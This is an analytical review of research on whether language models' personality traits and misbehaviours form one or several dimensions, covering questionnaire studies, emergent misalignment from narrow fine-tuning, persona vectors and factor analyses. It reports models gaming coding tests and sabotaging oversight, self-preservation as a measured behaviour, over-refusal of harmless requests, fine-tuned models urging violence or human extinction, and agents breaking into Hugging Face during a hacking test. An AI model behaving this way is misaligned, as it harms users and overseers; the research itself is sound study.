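Correlations between human traits come from differences between people, so a researcher who gives questionnaires to language models needs something in place of the people, such as different models, repeated answers from one model, or characters that a model plays. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used 50 invented characters and drew their trait profiles from the human correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues. If Stability or Plasticity appeared in those characters' answers, it would partly reflect the human correlations used to create them.

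Studies disagree on whether even the Big Five appear in language models' questionnaire answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models' answers lacked the blocks of correlated items found in human data. *LMLPA* (2024), which adapted a Big Five questionnaire for language models, reports fewer than five components and suggests that some traits had merged. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the five factors, most likely because they correlated too highly with each other. By contrast, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that Big Five Inventory items such as "is talkative" and "is reserved" sorted into the expected five groups in four models, and did so almost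 without exception when the analysis was repeated on resampled data.

Very high correlations among all five traits would fit a single block of desirable traits. Merged traits would fit either one block or two. Five clean groups would fit any higher-level structure, because the groups may still correlate. No study seems to have directly compared one block with two, so only indirect evidence is available.

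In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the tuned models, self-regulation correlated positively with Extraversion, Openness, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and negatively with Neuroticism. In the untuned models, only Conscientiousness and Agreeableness clearly correlated with it.

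In the regression relating each trait to self-regulation, Extraversion had the largest coefficient (23.3), and Openness (15.2) was also ahead of Conscientiousness (12.3) and Agreeableness (11.4). If the two metatraits described models, the Stability traits should have had larger coefficients than the Plasticity traits, Extraversion and Openness, because DeYoung defines Stability as the protection of goals from impulses. The result fits a single group of desirable traits better than two groups. This evidence is limited, because the regression doesn't test how the traits relate to each other. The 162 answers to each item also came from only six models, each answering 27 times, which makes them much less informative than answers from 162 different models.

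In two other results from the same study, the traits did not move as a single block. The tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones on Openness and Agreeableness and lower on Neuroticism, but Extraversion and Conscientiousness did not differ reliably. A general push towards the desirable end should have moved all five. Han and colleagues also told tuned models to play a highly self-regulated character. Conscientiousness rose sharply, but Agreeableness and Openness fell, and Neuroticism and Extraversion hardly changed. If the traits moved as one block, all the desirable ones should have risen. If they moved according to the Stability factor, Agreeableness and Emotional Stability should have risen with Conscientiousness. The analysis estimated each trait's change with the others held constant, so part of the fall in Agreeableness could be a statistical side effect of the large rise in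 Conscientiousness.

Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. He found five factors, none of which correlated reliably with any Big Five trait. The broadest, Responsiveness, resembles a general "good assistant" factor, since its items came from 11 of the 12 original kinds of behaviour. But Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, was almost unrelated to the other four factors (correlations of .09 or less). Models' descriptions of themselves therefore have a large desirable factor and at least one other that is nearly independent of it. The exact number of factors could change with a different set of models, because the factor analysis had only 25 models for 240 items.

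### Answers that make a good impression

*Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models generally scored high on Agreeableness, Openness and Conscientiousness and low on Neuroticism. These averages don't show whether the traits correlate. If every model gave itself the top score for kindness and reliability, the two scores could not correlate, because neither would vary. Desirable answering produces correlations only when some models do it more than others, or when one model does it more in some situations than in others.

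Language models seem to give more socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires when they can infer that someone is evaluating them. *The Personality Trap* (Contreras, 2026) attributes this finding to Salecha and colleagues (2024), who reported shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model answered more items, with larger shifts in more capable models. Combining answers from short and long sessions could therefore make all five traits correlate, even if nothing else connected them.

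Okada and colleagues produced the shift on purpose. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the 50 characters, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated single statements, all five traits moved towards the desirable end in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The models then saw the same statements in pairs and chose the one that fitted better. The two statements in each pair measured different traits and were almost equally desirable. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant.

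Like the neutrally worded items that Bäckström and Björklund gave to people, the pairs leave little room for flattering answers. Their main drawback was that their scores usually matched the characters' assigned profiles less closely than scores from single statements did, though the pairs were at a disadvantage because they yielded 30 answers instead of 60. Two of the nine models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also judged how desirable the statements were, and Okada and colleagues checked these judgements against human ones.

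Paired questions also need careful scoring to show how traits correlate. Choosing a statement about kindness over one about tidiness adds a point to Agreeableness and takes one away from Conscientiousness. Counting the choices would therefore lower the correlations between traits and could hide a real block of correlated desirable traits. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates each trait separately.

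The experiment shows that models can move all five traits in the desirable direction when told to, but not how much they do so when told to answer honestly.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

There are broader doubts about whether questionnaires measure anything in a model. *The Personality Trap* finds support for their validity and reliability, but names three teams that argue against using them. Contreras's review describes the main problems. Reordering the answer options or rephrasing the prompt can give the same model nearly the opposite profile. Dorner and colleagues found that models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points.

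This habit of agreeing can hide a desirable block. A model that agrees with everything scores higher on any scale with more ordinary than reversed items. If the Neuroticism scale is one of these, the model will look more anxious as well as kinder and more reliable, whereas halo makes it look less anxious. The two biases therefore push Neuroticism's correlations in opposite directions, so weak correlations don't show that both biases are absent.

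Contreras tested whether the models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. He gave the 25 models ordinary requests and collected 2,500 responses. Human raters scored 300 of the responses on his five factors, and three language models scored all of them. The table shows how the resulting scores correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-description with human ratings | Self-description with model judges | Human ratings with model judges |
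|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | -.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | -.14 | -.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | -.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were only weakly related to these ratings. The mismatch was clearest for Guardedness, the trait humans rated most reliably. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters thought it slightly more guarded. Human ratings contain error, but these were reliable enough to allow correlations with self-descriptions as high as .55 to .78, depending on the trait. Only the correlation for Verbosity came close to its limit, and its confidence interval included zero.

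Question format may explain part of the gap. The 25 models' ranking on questions about a tendency is unrelated to their ranking on questions about a concrete scenario, even though both kinds were written to measure the same thing. Models may therefore answer questionnaires in a way that doesn't carry over to conversation.

Han and colleagues found a similar gap with the Big Five. They gave 12 tuned models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those went in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised the Agreeableness they reported but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. In one large model, Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links went in the predicted direction,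 but the other models' results could have been chance.

Sycophancy is an imperfect test of Agreeableness, because a kind person can disagree with you. But two studies that used very different tasks both found a gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Contreras's items also described models' own habits, so the use of human questionnaires can't fully explain the gap. Even if models' Big Five scores formed one or two blocks, we couldn't infer that their good and bad behaviour would group in the same way.

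### Do models inherit halo from text?

Language models learn about people from written descriptions, which probably contain halo, as ratings do. A model trained on them could associate all the desirable trait words with one another even if kindness and cleverness were unrelated in people. Its associations would then reflect how people rate one another rather than the structure of personality.

Cutler and Condon's results fit the first part of this argument. The model's correlations between adjectives usually had the same sign as those in people's ratings, and were about three times as large on average. They say that about 96% of the significant correlations in the ratings had the same sign in the model, but their figures imply less than 91%. With 899 ratings, a correlation must be at least about .086 to be significant at their 1% level. The median was .069, so fewer than half of all pairs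 were significant. Pairs that were significant in the ratings but had the opposite sign in the model made up 4.5% of all pairs, and therefore more than 9% of the significant ones.

Cutler and Condon concluded that word meanings account for most of what different raters share. They regard this as support for the lexical hypothesis, the idea that language has come to record real differences between people. They distinguish their view from a 1970s argument that ratings reflect the rater's ideas about words more than the person being rated. Agreement between the model and the ratings doesn't show which view is right, because it would occur whether both reflected people accurately or both contained the same halo.

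A better test uses Openness/Intellect and Agreeableness, which halo links but which are nearly unrelated when different informants rate them. Among the German students, the two traits correlated .16 when one informant rated both and .05 when different informants did. In DeBERTa, the published loadings imply a correlation of about .61 between "intelligent" and "kind". The model's correlations are generally about three times as large, and dividing by three gives about .20, which is closer to the .16 with halo than to the .05 without it. The comparison is rough, and "intelligent" is a favourable example because Cutler and Condon listed it for its high loading. The two words might also be similar simply because both are praise, even if no writer exaggerated anyone's virtues.

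The argument works less well for self-descriptions. If the desirable block came directly from text, it should already be clear in models trained only to predict text. But Han and colleagues found that links between the traits and self-regulation were weaker and less consistent before instruction tuning than after it. Untuned models also gave more erratic answers, which would weaken any correlation, so the block may have been present but hard to detect. Still, the simplest explanation is that models learn from text which traits people admire, and learn in later training to describe themselves as having those traits.

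Inherited halo would also be a problem when one model rates another. Comparing informants removes halo only if their errors are unrelated, and models trained on similar text in similar ways may make the same errors. In Contreras's data, models' self-described Responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings by model judges but only .18 with human ratings of the same models. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = .04, uncorrected for multiple tests), and with 25 models Contreras could not rule out that the self-ratings, judge ratings and human ratings all reflect one common factor.

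## Do good and bad behaviour in language models form one cluster or several?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case of insecure code. Fine-tuning usually changes how a model does the task in the examples and little else, but this model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that is malicious or harmful to people.

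Emergent misalignment is evidence that bad behaviours have something in common, because training a model to write insecure code shouldn't change its advice about money unless something connects the two. But the connection doesn't have to be a single dimension. In people, Agreeableness correlates with Conscientiousness, and Extraversion correlates with Openness, without one factor behind all four.

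### Bad data, good data and rates of bad answers

Most studies of emergent misalignment use Betley's scoring method. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most useful controls, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, maths and science, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on the correct answers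 did not make it broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning itself is not the cause.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Between 27 and 35% of the model's answers to 168 unrelated questions were then misaligned, so most were still acceptable.

Low rates of misalignment need more caution. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data about unusual aesthetic tastes made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, and data about scatological tastes made 4.5% misaligned. An earlier study found 4.0% with insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. Small effects may therefore depend on superficial features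 of the training data, though such features are unlikely to explain a rate of 30%.

### One internal direction

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. To find a misalignment direction, they subtract the model's average activations over its aligned answers from its average activations over its misaligned answers. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which, much like a correlation, runs from -1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction).

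In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarities were mostly above .8. Directions taken from one model could also suppress misalignment in another. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the shared direction affects behaviour.

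Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They ranked 368 of the model's attention heads, components that carry information between words, by how much each moved the model towards its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output, misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23% for medical advice, from 51 to 13% for finance and from 42 to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference. This test used only nine questions, and the three datasets differ mainly in topic, since all of them give bad advice to people who ask for it.

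*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stronger intervention, in which the researchers removed one subspace (a set of one or more directions) from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. So misalignment in this experiment depended on a small part of the model's internal space.

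A small part of a model's activation space can still have several dimensions. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that ten components contained 60 to 70% of the information in the activations for misaligned answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding extracted harmful directions to a model caused more misalignment when the researchers kept more of the directions' dimensions. Ten dimensions are few compared with the thousands in the full space, but they could represent two or more separate kinds of bad behaviour.

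### What the shared direction depends on

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to datasets in other formats, including code. The table shows the cosine similarity between pairs of fine-tunes, averaged over the model's layers.

| Model | Fine-tunes compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | -.04 |
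| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | .18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | .80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | .46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | -.12 |

Bad medical advice and a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos have almost the same direction, even though only the advice can kill someone. The same medical advice has a noticeably different direction when rewritten as code. Similarity therefore seems to depend more on the format of the training data than on how harmful it is. This weakens both the idea of a single direction for evil and the use of low similarities as proof of different kinds of evil.

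Some of the low similarities could be due to noise. Training in the less effective format produced about half as many misaligned answers on average, and a direction estimated from few answers is imprecise. But noise wouldn't explain the results Li and colleagues got by removing directions from Olmo. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased them to 15.3%.

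Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads less to questions that are further from the training data, as measured in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged -.73. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found dissimilar directions for different domains and concluded that they are domain-specific, with no single "evilness" vector.

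Soligo's result therefore holds for fine-tunes in similar formats, such as the three kinds of bad advice, but probably not for all emergent misalignment.

### Different fine-tunes, different bad behaviour

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

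The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Its change in activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The ten features' directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, but not identical.

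The features also had different effects on behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

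These results are better evidence for several dimensions than the different directions are, because they are about what the models did. They don't show how many dimensions there are. The researchers chose the ten features by their effect on a single misalignment score, so they would have left out a feature that strongly affected one narrow kind of misbehaviour but barely changed that score.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture in four other models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play to get around its safety training). It also weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Misalignment may therefore involve losing a good character as well as gaining a bad one.

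In 2025, Chen and colleagues identified separate directions in language models' activations for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), which they called persona vectors. They found each direction by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show the trait with its activations when it was prompted to avoid it. Fine-tuning on narrow data moved models along these directions, and steering along them changed the corresponding behaviour.

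Chen and colleagues chose the three traits in advance, though, so naming three doesn't establish that there are three dimensions. The prompts also make some overlap likely. In a set published in *Steering at the Source* (2026), the evil prompts ask the model to harm and manipulate people, while the contrasting prompts ask it to be ethical, helpful and concerned with human wellbeing. That difference covers much of what separates a good assistant from a bad one. For all three traits, the contrasting prompt also starts by calling the model a helpful assistant, so all three directions may partly point away from the helpful assistant character.

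A single direction can also cover several kinds of behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil answers into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a threat to one's ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. The second and third were rare. The share of sadism grew early in training while the direction was changing, so "evil" did not mean exactly the same thing at each stage.

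Fine-tuning may itself reduce the number of dimensions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmful data also makes a model's characters coarser and more binary. If so, bad behaviours could go together in misaligned models because fine-tuning erased the distinctions between them.

### Harm and self-description come apart

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the model nearly always chose the description of a misaligned AI over that of an aligned one as more like itself. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, it always chose the aligned AI, yet it still gave harmful answers. With this second group of datasets, at least one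 of ten attempts was harmful for 65 to 97% of the questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 87 to 93% for the first group.

A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. This fits the earlier finding that models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to their conduct, but it does not divide bad behaviour into types. If a study mixes self-descriptions with behaviour, it could find two factors that do not correspond to two kinds of misbehaviour.

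### When researchers correlate many behaviours

The closest equivalent to the research on the Big Five is to measure many behaviours in many models and see how they correlate. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) did this with 37 behaviours in 24 models. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of .54, and one component explained 60.2% of the variance. Only self-preservation had a negative loading, at -.11. With 24 models, that is close enough to zero that self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

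This is the best evidence that good and bad behaviour form one dimension. Like the case for a general factor of personality, it is limited because a strong first component doesn't rule out two correlated clusters. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it explains, with each behaviour contributing one unit. The researchers kept only components with eigenvalues larger than they would expect from random data, which with 24 models meant above 5.34. Suppose the 37 behaviours formed two nearly equal clusters, with correlations of .65 within each cluster and .43 between them. The average correlation would still be .54, but the second component would have an eigenvalue of only about 4.4, so it could easily fall below the cutoff.

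Differences between developers are another possible cause. If some give their models more thorough safety training than others, most behaviours will improve together across models, even if the behaviours are fairly separate within any one model. Comparing versions of the same model fine-tuned in different ways avoids this problem.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured changes in eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The test had 3,202 items, while most earlier studies used eight to fifty questions. They excluded items from the same field as the training data, and compared nearly every fine-tuned model with one trained on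 the same prompts but with good answers.

Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. For example, one might become more deceptive and another more abusive. This supports more than one dimension, but each model was fine-tuned only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between profiles are probably due to chance.

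Domingues and colleagues also report an effective dimensionality of 1.63, on a scale that would be 1 if all eight behaviours always changed together and 8 if they changed independently. This shows that the changes are strongly related, but not whether they form one cluster or two. By the usual formula, eight behaviours that all correlated .75 with one another would give a value of about 1.6, and so would two clusters of four with correlations of .90 within each cluster and .60 between them.

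In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. They tested 24 traits, from cooperation to spitefulness, in three models. They raised each trait by several methods, such as prompting, fine-tuning on 50 examples or rewarding the model for showing it. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target. An exploratory factor analysis found three clusters of traits that together accounted for about half of the variance.

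Three clusters are evidence against a single dimension, though the number depends on which traits the researchers included and how they decided when to stop extracting factors. The clusters may also depend on how the researchers changed the model, whereas stable traits should be connected in much the same way whatever the method. The effects of fine-tuning in one model predicted its effects in the others well (rank correlation .71), but the effects of rewards predicted those of fine-tuning less well (.42).

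Hunter and colleagues also found what they call drift, changes that occur whichever trait they train. Drift moved one Qwen model back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. Because drift changes the same set of traits in every fine-tune, it could create a general factor much as halo does in people's ratings. A single judge model scored all 24 traits, which could also add some halo. The researchers reduced this risk by removing test questions that affected scores on other traits.

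Correlations between human traits predicted the effects of fine-tuning only moderately well. Hunter and colleagues matched each of the 24 traits to its nearest equivalent in human psychology and used the human correlations as forecasts, which had a rank correlation of .32 with the actual effects. Cooperation was one of the clearest failures. In people it correlates with Agreeableness, but training a model to be more cooperative lowered its agreeableness and its care for users, and made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

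### Dimensions beyond the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open models to each play 275 roles, such as ghost and bard, and recorded the average activations for each role. The largest component ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and was very similar in all three models. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, lay at one end. Steering the models away from that end made them more willing to adopt other identities.

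Models may therefore have a single good-bad dimension because developers trained them to play one character, and bad behaviour is whatever happens when they leave it. But misalignment isn't just distance from the assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a subspace involved in misalignment that overlapped with the assistant direction, with a cosine similarity of .57. Removing only the non-overlapping part during fine-tuning still reduced misalignment to zero.

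Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, comparing prompts that encouraged each trait with prompts that discouraged it. Four components explained 70% of the variance in the Gemma and Qwen models, and seven explained the same share in Llama. The table shows some of the most extreme traits on the first two components.

| Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
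| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, conscientious against edgy, mercurial, goofy | literal, efficient, concise against charismatic, curious, exploratory |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, methodical, conscientious against mercurial, temperamental, irreverent | literal, grounded, understated against eloquent, philosophical, artistic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious against flippant, impulsive, bitter | reserved, detached, grounded against dramatic, poetic, artistic |

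The first two components look a lot like Stability and Plasticity. The first combines calm with conscientiousness and, in Llama, with kindness. In Gemma, the second combines charisma, which belongs to Extraversion, with curiosity, which belongs to Openness. Lu and colleagues describe the charismatic, curious end as having a "curious, exploratory energy", which is close to DeYoung's account of Plasticity.

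In two of the three models, the third component separates much of Agreeableness from calm and conscientiousness, although Stability should include all three. In Qwen it runs from benevolent, forgiving and empathetic to cynical, callous and erudite, and in Gemma from empathetic and accommodating to dominant and arrogant. The components are also uncorrelated by construction, like varimax factors, and rotating them might give a different result.

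The traits also describe how a model writes when told to adopt a style, which differs from how it behaves by default. A dramatic, poetic model isn't necessarily harmful. So even if models have a Plasticity-like dimension, it may have little to do with good and bad behaviour.

### Hostility or loss of restraint?

If bad behaviour divides into two or more clusters, three divisions seem plausible. No study seems to have tested any of them directly.

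One division is between hostility and loss of restraint. A hostile model volunteers harm, like the one that suggested robbing a bank. A model without restraint does harm mainly when asked, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Domingues and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. They distinguish this from emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads well beyond what the user asked for.

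The best evidence for this division comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request, without teaching it to refuse harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not broadly malicious. So a model can lack restraint without being generally hostile. Fine-tuning this version on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning.

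But other evidence suggests that hostility and loss of restraint occur together. In experiments that rewarded models for wrong answers, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. In Hunter's study, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests (a failure of restraint) by .84 in standardised units and punitiveness (which is closer to hostility) by .62. Llama's first trait component also puts "impulsive" and "bitter" at the same end. Hostility and loss of restraint may therefore be two correlated clusters, like Stability and Plasticity in self-ratings.

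### Moral failings or incompetence?

Language models may differ in whether they give bad answers through something like malice or through lack of ability, much as a con man differs from an honest but incompetent adviser. The toxic persona feature supports this division, since it increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. The separate directions for evil and hallucination also support it.

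In Wang's experiments, however, training on wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment in every field of advice, including maths and science. If incompetence and immorality were separate, a model trained on wrong answers about science should become worse at science but not more malicious. One reply is that GPT-4o could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the training may have taught it something more like lying than ignorance. Under that interpretation, true incompetence would mean losing the ability to answer, which Domingues and colleagues try to rule out by measuring capability separately.

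The scoring method could also create this division artificially. Domingues and colleagues score four behaviours (abuse, hostility to humans, weapons and dangerous content) by whether the model avoids harmful content, so a refusal counts as a good answer. They score the other four, including hallucination and sycophancy, against a reference answer or known fact, and leave refusals out. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often, the first four may all get worse together, while the other four need not change. The behaviours would then form two clusters that look like morality and accuracy but partly reflect the two scoring rules.

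### Restraint or initiative?

The last division most resembles the two metatraits. One cluster would contain failures of restraint and reliability, such as losing composure, breaking commitments and ignoring instructions. The other would contain too much or too little initiative and exploration, such as looking for ways around a restriction or acquiring resources nobody offered. This division is the most speculative of the three, because most tests of misalignment use single questions, which give a model little chance to explore.

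Two results are consistent with a separate cluster of bad behaviours that involve initiative. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not follow the general factor, and it is closer to initiative than to rudeness or dishonesty. Wang and colleagues found that training models to cheat on real coding tasks made them more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Cheating on a test often takes some inventiveness, so the cluster might include it. However, deception would belong with unreliability, and Wang and colleagues' result could equally well reflect a division between hostile and non-hostile misbehaviour.

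Other results count against it. Hunter and colleagues found that increasing a model's taste for risk raised its compliance with harmful requests by .65, which links something like initiative to a failure of restraint. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), a preliminary study of very small models, found that the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the one for Extraversion and had little or no similarity to the one for Openness, whereas a Plasticity-like cluster should involve both traits.

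An attack in July 2026 illustrates how hard it is to tell restraint from initiative. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

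Wanting to understand the scorer sounds like exploration, and breaking into a company to do it sounds like a lack of restraint. But the attack could also show persistence, which in DeYoung's theory is closer to high than low Stability. The 700 agents also aren't independent cases, since they exchanged messages and may have copied one another.

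## How to test for one dimension against two in language models

A single incident can't show which behaviours go together, just as one anxious and unreliable man can't show that anxious people tend to be unreliable. Psychologists compared many people on several traits and had more than one informant rate each person to deal with the halo effect. A study of language models needs a counterpart for each of these methods.

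| In studies of people | Possible counterparts in language models |
|---|---|
| Persons | Different models, fine-tuned versions of one model, or characters that one model plays |
| Informants | Judge models, human raters, tests with known answers, or measurements of activations |
| Traits | Tendencies such as deceiving users, insulting them or seeking resources, each measured with many tasks |

### What counts as a person?

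A correlation across persons reflects whatever makes those persons differ, so the choice of persons can change the structure that a researcher finds.

A general factor across language models may partly reflect differences in their capability. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the general factor correlated .72 with an index of capability across the 19 of 24 models that the index covered. A typical behaviour loaded about .78 on the factor, so it should correlate about .78 × .72 = .56 with capability. Two such behaviours would correlate about .56 × .56 = .31 even if they had only capability in common. The actual average correlation between behaviours was .54, so capability could explain more than half of it.

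Models also differ in release date. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied records of 80 models carrying out multi-step tasks with tools. Newer models stated their plans more often (a correlation of .42 with release date) and used fewer cooperative words such as "we" and "please" (-.68). If release date were the only link between these two habits, they would correlate at about -.29 (.42 × -.68).

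Fine-tuned versions of one model share a developer and a starting point, which removes these differences. But they aren't a random sample. They differ mainly in the datasets that researchers chose, whereas people differ because of countless genes and experiences that no researcher picked. Suppose hostility and carelessness are separate tendencies. If half the datasets raise both and half raise neither, the two will correlate perfectly across the fine-tunes. If the researcher then adds an equal number of datasets, half raising only hostility and half only carelessness, the correlation falls to zero. Domingues and colleagues used 13 datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment, and this kind of selection favours a single dimension.

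Different fine-tunes also have some of the same side effects. When Hunter and colleagues predicted each fine-tune's side effects from the average of the others, the rank correlation with the real effects was .58. Subtracting this average removes only the part that is the same every time, so a fine-tune with larger side effects than the others will still change on all the affected traits at once. In an earlier experiment, the team had also found that a Llama model trained on three other models' ordinary answers took on some of their traits (the correlation was .90 for one of the three). If one model writes all the hostile examples and another writes all the careless ones, the two clusters may therefore partly reflect which model wrote the examples.

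A researcher can easily create hundreds of prompted characters. However, a model told to play a hostile character draws on what it learned about hostile people, which may include the halo in its training text. The correlations would then reflect what the model learned about character more than its own tendencies. In Hunter's study, the effects of telling a model to show a trait had a rank correlation of .58 with the effects of fine-tuning it to show the same trait. The effects of putting eight examples in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well in an untuned Qwen model (.67) but poorly in the assistant version (.16).

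Hunter and colleagues combined prompted, fine-tuned and reward-trained versions of each model, 73 to 89 per model. Comparison with random data supported three factors in two of the three models and four in the third. When the analysis included only the fine-tunes that raised a trait, 14 to 18 per model, the comparison supported one or two factors. The smaller sample could explain the drop, because random data produce larger components when the sample is smaller. Still, a structure would be more convincing if it appeared separately across models, across fine-tunes and across characters.

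### What counts as an informant?

*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) has already applied the idea of using several observers to language models. It cites research in which ratings by others often predicted people's success at school and work better than self-ratings did. Models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour, so judges are the obvious first choice.

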